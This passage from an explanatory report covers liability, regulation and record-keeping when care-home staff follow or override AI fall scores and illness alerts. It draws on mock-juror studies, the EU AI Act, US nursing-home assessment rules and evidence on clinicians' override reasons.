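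Even without AB 2575, the developer would probably struggle to avoid all liability. Courts usually treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was unforeseeable, and a company that labels a resident "low risk" can easily foresee that staff will believe it. Existing law also bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to an analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee. The veto therefore matters less to this family than one might think from the union's campaign.

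It would be harder for the family to show that somebody was negligent and that a precaution would have prevented the fall. A fall after a low score proves little, as the Sydney checklist showed. The family's case against the home would be stronger if the assistant had seen that the resident was unsteady but had no way to get the precautions changed. The family would need evidence of that, such as a note in the home's records.

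### How mock jurors assign blame

Lawyers settle most such cases before trial, based partly on what they guess a jury would think. Nearly all the experiments on this concern doctors.

In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults read about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor followed or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more favourably for following advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care did not get a similar benefit, so a doctor can give the usual treatment and still be judged less favourably because an AI recommended something else.

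In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested a case closer to an ignored alert by asking 1,334 adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. More participants sided with the patient who was suing when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag than when the AI had also missed the problem. The shares were 73% and 50% for the brain bleed, and 79% and 64% for lung cancer.

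Agreeing with the software helped the defence much less than disagreeing with it hurt. With no AI involved, 56% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case, which was not clearly different from the 50% when the AI had made the same mistake. The nursing home's case is similar because the assistant followed a reassuring score. If the results carry over, pointing to that score will not be much of a defence.

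Participants who were told how often the AI raised false flags were less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, the share who did so fell from 73% to 49%. A care home should therefore know what share of its tool's flags are correct. If only one illness flag in 40 is correct, a jury that doesn't know this may think a nurse who dismissed a flag ignored a reliable warning.

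The order of work may also affect blame. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with just over half when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing that result. Recording a nurse's observation before showing her the score might therefore reduce blame as well as automation bias.

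The public also tends to blame the clinician more than the software company. In a 2021 survey by Dhruv Khullar and colleagues, 66% of the public thought a physician should be liable for an error involving AI, and 33% thought the vendor should be. Among physicians, the figures were 57% and 44%.

Jurors might be more forgiving of a care assistant than of a radiologist, because the assistant has less training and authority, or less forgiving, because walking beside an unsteady woman takes no medical knowledge. The experiments can't settle this, or show how a jury would treat a nurse who rejects a low score and gives extra care, since the outcome is usually better or no different and nobody sues.

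A home could make the mistake of telling staff to follow every flag so that no jury can criticise them. Residents with high fall scores would then spend more time in chairs. That harm is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a broken hip, which is a good reason not to base care policy on fear of lawsuits.

### The federal Right to Override Act

The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would deal with the same problem nationally. Unlike the Californian bills, it defines "override", roughly as a health professional's decision not to follow the output of clinical AI.

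The bill also provides for a committee that includes workers to oversee the software. This could be more useful than the right to override, because overriding individual flags doesn't change the threshold that triggers them. Workers on the committee could ask for a different threshold, or ask why the night shift gets more alerts than it can answer. A home with 30 beds and one nurse would probably need to share a committee with other homes.

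S. 2997 has not become law. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between a system's supplier and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The supplier must design a "high-risk" system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop it.

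The care home, as deployer, must assign this oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. This comes close to requiring a decision owner. The home must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must tell affected workers and their representatives. If the home has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the supplier.

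If these duties had applied to the South Australian pilot, staff would have needed the authority to use the pause control as well as access to it. The health department could hardly have called the oversight effective when there were too few people to answer the alerts.

Whether a tool is high-risk depends on what it is for. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this certification, so a learned model that warns of acute illness would normally be high-risk.

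It is less clear whether EU medical device law covers fall prediction. The law covers software for predicting disease and for monitoring an injury, but its definition doesn't include predicting injuries. A supplier could therefore argue that a fall score isn't a medical device. That argument is weaker if the software also advises staff to review a resident's medicines, as the Sydney dashboard does.

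The Act separately lists sensitive uses of AI that count as high-risk, including allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits and monitoring their performance. Software that forecasts that the evening shift needs three carers would not usually count, but software that gives a carer more residents because she has worked quickly in the past would. The list also includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, so a machine-learning version of Australia's home-care tool would be high-risk in Europe.

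The Act's definition of AI excludes fixed rules written entirely by people. Neither NEWS2 nor a staffing formula based on standard task times is high-risk under the Act.

| Tool | Probable status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model that warns of acute illness | High-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Learned fall prediction | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
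| AI that assigns work by carers' behaviour or traits | High-risk as a listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Forecast of total staff hours | Usually not high-risk | None |
| Fixed scoring rule | Not AI under the Act | None |

None of the high-risk duties is in force as of December 2026. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to medical devices a year later, but the EU postponed both dates. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly through device law, so the rules for devices could change again.

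Homes that buy software now may never come fully under these duties. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to it only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities face stricter rules. A home that wants the protections can ask for them in its contract instead of waiting until 2028.

### What a home can transfer by contract

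A home's contract with a vendor can require the vendor to pay part of a claim, carry insurance, disclose error rates and warn the home before changing the model. The contract can't take away a resident's right to sue the home, because the resident never agreed to it, and it can't transfer the duties that come with the home's licence. Federal rules hold US nursing homes responsible for the quality of services they buy from outside, and AB 1979 places its duty on the facility.

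The contract may also cap how much the vendor has to pay. If the cap is one year's fees of $20,000 and the home has to pay $420,000, the home is still $400,000 short. A small vendor may not be able to pay even what it promised, so the home should check the vendor's insurance as well as the contract's wording.

Vendor contracts often describe the software's output as advice and require staff to check it. A home should treat such a clause as a commitment to provide enough staff for the checks. In the earlier example, checking a day's 30 illness flags took five hours. A home that accepts the clause without staff to do this work makes it easier for the vendor to blame the home when something goes wrong.

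Californian homes will be in a better position to negotiate from 1 January 2027, when a companion law, SB 503, takes effect along with AB 1979. SB 503 requires developers to tell health facilities about a system's intended uses, known risks and performance, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The law firm expects facilities to welcome the requirement, since developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information. But the information goes to the facility, and now that AB 2575's notice is gone, a nurse may see it only if the home passes it on.

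European residents will have a stronger claim against the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and that liability isn't reduced if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. A nurse's failure to override defective software would therefore not reduce what the resident could recover from the manufacturer. The resident still has to show that the software was defective. The directive covers rule-based software as well as learned models, so it applies to some tools that the AI Act doesn't cover.

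A home can also take on a supplier's duties by accident. The AI Act treats a deployer as a system's supplier if the deployer changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A home might do this by rating individual carers with software sold for forecasting total staff hours.

An employment contract can assign tasks, require training and oblige a nurse to give a reason for ignoring a flag, but it can't transfer the home's liability to the nurse. The home remains liable to the resident for its employees' negligence, and California law generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur while doing their jobs or following instructions. Employees can't waive this protection in advance.

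The home also cannot relieve a nurse of her professional duties. If a registered nurse follows a score that any competent nurse would have questioned, the nursing board can discipline her even if the home told her to follow it. A nurse told to follow such a score should object in writing.

A care assistant is in a weaker position because she usually can't change the care plan. A clause making her "responsible for overriding inaccurate scores" would not protect the home from claims by the resident's family. It would also be unfair unless the home gave her a way to get the precautions changed during the same shift.

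## Recording a decision that departs from a flag: the Care Area Assessment in US nursing homes

US nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, already have to record what they did about a flag, whether or not they agreed with it. They do this through the Care Area Assessment, which is part of the standard resident assessment that federal rules require. The instructions are in CMS's *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Resident Assessment Instrument (RAI) Manual*, whose current edition took effect on 1 October 2025. The flags come from fixed rules, not a learned model. Assisted living homes don't have to use the Care Area Assessment.

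### From an answer to a care plan

Staff begin with the Minimum Data Set, a long questionnaire about the resident, including their memory, mood, movement, medicines and recent falls. Certain answers trigger one or more of 20 "care areas", such as delirium, pain and falls. A recent fall, wandering or taking an antidepressant is enough on its own to trigger the falls area. Around half of American nursing home residents take an antidepressant, so most residents probably trigger this area at some point.

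Suppose a woman falls at home and moves into a nursing home a month later. Her fall triggers the falls care area, and a nurse has to find out why she fell. The nurse might check her blood pressure when she stands up, her eyesight, her shoes and her medicines, and ask her what happened. The manual has a checklist for this, though homes may use another method. The nurse and colleagues then decide whether her care plan should deal with falls.

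The summary page has one row for each care area. Staff tick one box if the area was triggered and a second if the care plan addresses it. Beside the boxes they write the date of the reasoning and where to find it in the resident's record. The reasoning can be anywhere in the record, such as in a progress note, but it should cover the causes of the problem, the risks and any referrals. A registered nurse signs for the assessment, and whoever completed the care-planning decision signs separately.

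For a new resident, staff must finish the assessment by the 14th day and the planning decision within seven days after that. An interim care plan, due within 48 hours of admission, covers the resident in the meantime. Staff repeat the full process every year and after any significant change in the resident's condition.

An earlier version of this process appears on the form in CMS's *RAI Version 2.0 Manual Appendix C* (2002). The instruction for a triggered problem was "Proceed to RAP Review once triggered", where RAP was the earlier name for the follow-up assessment. The form also had a signature line for the care-planning decision. Each problem took either one or two answers to trigger, so anyone could work out why a flag had appeared.

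A trigger requires the home to investigate a problem but doesn't determine whether it goes in the care plan. If the woman fell because of a blood pressure drug that her doctor has since stopped, the nurse may reasonably leave falls out of the plan and explain why. If the nurse includes falls, the nurse still has to record the reasoning. Staff therefore can't avoid giving a reason by agreeing with the flag, which is the form's best feature for anyone designing a record for AI outputs.

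The Care Area Assessment has gaps as a model for handling AI risk scores, though. Staff must document their reasoning only for areas that were triggered, so if a resident has no flag for falls, the falls row on the summary page stays blank. The manual expects staff to plan for any other problem they find, but nothing on that page prompts them to look. The process is also far too slow for a score that changes every day.

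### Does it become box-ticking?

A nurse who is short of time can tick "addressed in care plan" for every triggered care area and paste in a standard paragraph. This is probably also the safest choice, because an inspector is more likely to ask about a missing plan than an unnecessary one. But it makes the care plan so long that staff struggle to find the few precautions that matter for the resident.

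The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2013 that for 37% of Medicare-funded nursing home stays, either the care plan fell short of the requirements or staff didn't provide the care in it. In 2012, the same office reported that 99% of the records of residents taking newer antipsychotic drugs failed at least one federal requirement for assessments or care plans. A failure rate that high suggests both that the requirements are hard to meet and that homes are careless about them.

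Both reports examined records from before October 2010, when the Care Area Assessment replaced the older form. They checked whether the required documents existed and matched, which is easier than checking whether a nurse thought about the resident. They therefore show that paperwork can differ from the care residents receive, but not how often the written reasoning reflects what a nurse actually thought.

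Some evidence does favor the assessment. Catherine Hawes and colleagues (1997) compared more than 2,000 residents in ten states in 1990, before homes adopted the standard assessment, with a similar group in 1993. Care plans had become more comprehensive, and homes were using fewer restraints and urinary catheters. Other nursing home reforms took effect in the same years and every home had to adopt the assessment, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the assessment itself.

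### What clinicians write when they dismiss an alert

The best evidence on override reasons comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and similar risks. None of the studies below took place in a care home, but they cover millions of overrides and suggest that requiring a reason does not reliably produce a real one.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden alerts in two Saudi hospitals. Staff could explain an override by picking from a drop-down list of 11 options or typing their own reason.

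| What staff entered | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.3% |
| Nothing | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Free text | Under 0.5% |

The most commonly chosen option records who approved the override but not why. Of the 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand included readable text, including "DR DECISOON" and "allowed by doctor". A few entries were useful, such as one explaining that the patient was struggling with refills.

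A reason can also be clear but untrue. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of American primary care, examined 496 overrides of warnings about drug interactions. In 44% of them the prescriber chose the reason "will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked the charts for 121 of those cases in which the override was otherwise appropriate, and only 43 of the patients (36%) had been monitored. Some prescribers chose "patient has already tolerated combination" when the chart contained no evidence of it.

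Most of the prescribers who promised to monitor a patient probably meant it, but nothing in the software reminded them to do so a week later. A care home's record could have the same weakness if "will keep an eye on her" counts as a complete entry.

The same study judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, most often because the drug combination could cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, found override rates as high as 96.2%. Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were usually appropriate, while overrides of warnings about kidney function, older patients and drug interactions were appropriate much less often. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with more harm from drugs. A home therefore can't judge its overrides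 by their rate alone, since a high rate may mean bad alerts or bad decisions.

Drop-down lists are quick to use and their answers are easy to count, but staff have to fit what they know into preset categories. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The software counted 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) as overridden. In 650 of those 742 cases, doctors had chosen "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient", so they were checking before they decided, as one would want.

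In that study's 98 free-text comments, doctors gave reasons that the list had left out. They wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that the decision belonged to another physician, that the alert disrupted their work, or that they disagreed with it. Such comments can also help identify faulty software. Skye Aaron and colleagues (2019) found malfunctioning alerts in an American hospital system partly by searching override comments for signs of irritation.

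Most people leave free-text fields blank. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers chose "other" 98 times and gave an explanation only 18 of those times. A care home could combine a short list of reason types with one line for the fact behind the choice, such as "antibiotic is preventive". The list should also include "no reason given", because an honest blank is better than filler such as "CCCC" and the home can learn from how often staff choose it.

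### A short record for AI outputs

The record below adapts the Care Area Assessment to outputs that change daily or arrive during a shift. The software should fill in the first row automatically and save a copy of what was on the screen, because the score may change by the next day and the vendor may update the model. The record covers two invented cases, one in which a nurse sets aside a high fall score and one in which a nurse acts on an alert for acute illness.

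| | Fall score set aside | Illness alert followed |
|---|---|---|
| Output, time and version | Stage 4 of 4, 3 March, 09:10, fall model 3.2. Suggests a sensor mat. Latest mobility data from 12 January | "Possible acute illness", 3 March, 14:20, note-reading tool 1.8. Based on two notes: "sleepy" and "ate little" |
| What staff observed | Before opening the score: not worried. Gets up from her chair unaided and walks steadily to the dining room with her frame | Before opening the alert: worried. 24 breaths a minute, 37.9°C. The assistant who washes her finds her more confused than yesterday |
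| What the system could not know | Her antibiotic is preventive and she has no infection. Her last sensor mat woke her, and she jumped up in a fright | Both notes describe the same lunch. Nobody had taken her temperature since yesterday |
| The resident's view | Knows she could fall. Does not want a mat | Wants treatment, in the home if possible. Her care plan agrees |
| Decision and reason | No mat, because she is steady and the last one made her less safe. Keep the frame and night light | Called the doctor at 14:40 because of fast breathing and new confusion. Would have called without the alert |
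| Decision owner | Registered nurse (name) | Registered nurse (name) for the call, doctor (name) for treatment |
| Time for review | 10 March, or after any fall, new medicine or change in walking | 16:40, with a full set of measurements |

The nurse in the second case agrees with the software and still gives a reason based on examining the resident, since "the alert went off" would not be enough. If staff have to explain only disagreement, agreeing becomes the quicker choice on a busy shift, and the home's paperwork encourages automation bias. The home will also have no notes on agreements to compare with its overrides when it wants to know which decisions were better.

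The row on information unavailable to the system is useful even when the nurse follows the alert. Here it shows that two apparent warnings came from a single observation, so the alert was weaker evidence than it looked. The nurse's own measurements, rather than the alert, justify the call.

The resident's view has its own row because refusing a precaution is different from disagreeing about the risk, as with the high-risk resident who wants to keep walking. In the fall example, the nurse's assessment and the woman's refusal both support leaving out the mat. If the woman had been unsteady and still refused it, the nurse should write that the score may well be right and that the resident declined the precaution.

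The last row covers cases where staff said they would monitor but didn't. The software should show the decision to whoever is on duty when the review is due, since the nurse who made it may be off shift.

An unanswered alert needs the separate entry proposed after the South Australian pilot. If staff have to fill in the decision record for an alert that nobody saw, they will have to invent a decision. (A manager's refused request for more staff also belongs elsewhere, in the record of disputed shifts proposed for staffing forecasts.)

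### Wording that presumes the system right

Software vendors and managers often call agreement with a tool "compliance", so a nurse who overrides the tool counts as non-compliant before anyone has checked whether it was correct.

| Wording with a built-in verdict | Neutral wording |
|---|---|
| Nurse failed to comply with the high-risk alert | Nurse examined her at 14:35 and did not call the doctor, because her breathing and temperature were normal for her |
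| Deviation from the recommended care plan | The care plan differs from the tool's suggestion |
| Staff ignored the alert | No response recorded by 02:20. Both carers were lifting another resident |
| Resident non-compliant with fall precautions | Resident declined the sensor mat |
| False alarm | Nurse found no sign of acute illness at 14:35. Recheck at 18:00 |
| 82% compliance with fall scores | Staff agreed with 82% of fall scores |

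Anyone who records the alert as a "false alarm" assumes the opposite, that the nurse was right and the system wrong. Nobody knows that yet at 14:35, and that entry may discourage the evening shift from looking again.

Wording like this can affect what later readers do. In a 2018 experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues, 413 medical students and trainee doctors read one of two notes about an imaginary patient with sickle cell pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used disparaging language. Those who read the disparaging note thought worse of the patient and chose less aggressive pain treatment. The experiment tested language about patients, so it is only indirect evidence about language describing staff, but an investigator who opens a file headed "deviation" is likely to prejudge the decision.

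Neutral wording should still be specific. "Clinical judgement used" is neutral but as useless as "physician approved override". If a nurse never went to look at the resident, staff should write that plainly in the record.

### Reviewing overrides in groups

A nurse's decision to set aside a high score may have been a good one even if the resident falls a week later. Suppose nurses set aside 30 high scores for residents who seem steady, and each really has a 15% chance of falling in the next month. We would expect four or five of them to fall, and the chance that at least one will is 99%. A home that treats every such fall as an error will find an error nearly every month, even if its nurses judge perfectly.

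The reverse mistake is to call a score wrong because the resident didn't fall. If a score means a 36% chance of falling, 64 of every 100 residents with that score will not fall. If staff added precautions, these may also have prevented some falls (the treatment paradox).

People who know how a case ended are also poor judges of the decision. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) had 112 anaesthetists rate the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A home should therefore have a second nurse check a sample of records without being told which residents fell. That nurse can judge whether the reason was specific, whether someone examined the resident and whether the review happened on time.

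A home, or more often a chain, can learn from outcomes when it adds up many decisions. This table shows a hypothetical group of 200 residents with high fall scores. Before opening each score, nurses noted whether the resident seemed steady.

| Nurse's earlier note (invented figures) | Decision | Residents | Fell within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Precaution declined | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Steady | Precaution added | 40 | 6 (15%) |
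| Unsteady | Precaution declined | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Unsteady | Precaution added | 100 | 36 (36%) |
| All | Precaution declined | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All | Precaution added | 140 | 42 (30%) |

Nurses mostly declined precautions for steady residents, who were less likely to fall anyway. The lower fall rate for overrides in the last two rows is therefore not evidence that the overrides were good decisions or that precautions cause falls. Among steady residents, the fall rate was almost the same with or without precautions. That is mildly reassuring about the overrides, though with only 50 residents the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

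We can't draw conclusions about unsteady residents from the table, because nurses declined a precaution for only ten of them. The reviewer should read those ten records individually. The nurses may have had good reasons, such as a resident's refusal, or a nurse may have been declining precautions to save time.

The table suggests that the nurses had information the model's score didn't include. All 200 residents had high scores, but 36% of those who seemed unsteady fell, compared with 16% of those who seemed steady. Most of the unsteady residents had extra precautions, so the difference might have been larger without them. If the precautions prevented a quarter of falls, 48 of the 100 unsteady residents in the fourth row would have fallen without them, and the tool would have looked more accurate.

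Sorting the overrides by reason is often more useful than counting falls. If 15 of the 60 notes mention a preventive antibiotic, the developer should change how the model handles antibiotics so that nurses do not have to keep explaining the same override. The reviewer should also separate the records by model version and by shift. The reviewer does not need to look at nurses' names until there is a pattern that only one person's decisions could explain. Even then, that nurse may simply look after the residents whom the model scores inaccurately.

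Residents' official assessments also undercount falls. The inspector general reported in 2025 that nursing homes had left 43% of falls with major injury and hospitalization out of these assessments. Homes may record more falls internally, but a review that relies on the official assessments could miss a large share of the most serious ones. If staff are less likely to report a fall after an override, overrides will look safer than they were.

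CMS also revised its instructions on defining falls and major injuries in the edition that took effect in October 2025. *A Fresh Look at Falls* (Kaldy, 2026) reports that revised guidance for inspectors affects how homes define, manage and document falls. Reviewers who compare falls in the summer of 2025 with falls in the summer of 2026 could mistake the effect of a new definition for a change in safety.

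### The time it takes, and which decisions need no note

The full record might take three minutes if the software fills in the first row. In the earlier example of a home with 100 residents, full records for the 48 fall flags in six months would take less than two and a half hours in total. But full records for the same home's 30 illness flags a day would take an hour and a half every day, and staff would soon be typing filler such as "CCCC" instead of reasons.

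How much staff write should depend on how the decision affects the resident, whether or not they agree with the software. A full record is worth the time if the decision changes care beyond the current shift, restricts the resident, leads to treatment or a hospital transfer, or leaves someone's concern unaddressed. For example, declining a sensor mat for a flagged resident and keeping a resident in a chair because of her score both need a full record.

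These decisions need no note:

- Giving a resident extra attention that doesn't restrict her, such as looking in more often or walking beside her, whatever her score.
- Continuing care that is already in her plan when a new flag suggests the same thing.
- Keeping an earlier decision when the same flag comes back before the review date and nothing about the resident has changed.

When a nurse checks an illness alert and dismisses it, she or he needs to write one line with the time, "as usual" and the time of the recheck. At 15 seconds each, 30 such notes a day take seven and a half minutes. Staff write no note when they give more care than the score suggests, so a home that wants to know how often this happens will have to look at care plans.

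Staff may reasonably fear that anything they write will be used against them. In the US government's surveys of safety culture in nursing homes, questions about whether mistakes are held against staff have tended to get some of the lowest scores. The note is also part of the resident's record, so inspectors and the family's lawyers can usually obtain it. Staff may also worry about how a jury might treat a nurse who rejected correct advice.

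A manager can't truthfully promise that a note will stay private, but can promise in the written policy not to discipline anyone for an override that followed a proper assessment. Discipline should be for failing to look at the resident or for writing something false. The group review has somewhat more protection if the home's quality committee does it, because federal rules limit when regulators can demand the committee's records. The rules also bar sanctions based on the committee's good-faith attempts to find and correct problems. Protection in a lawsuit depends on state law.

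For most staff, a specific note written at the time is probably safer than none. A nurse who wrote at 09:20 that the resident walked steadily and refused the mat can cite that note if the resident falls at 16:00. An entry first made at 17:00, after the fall, looks like an excuse even if it is true. A nurse who later remembers something important should add a new entry with its own time and leave the original unchanged.
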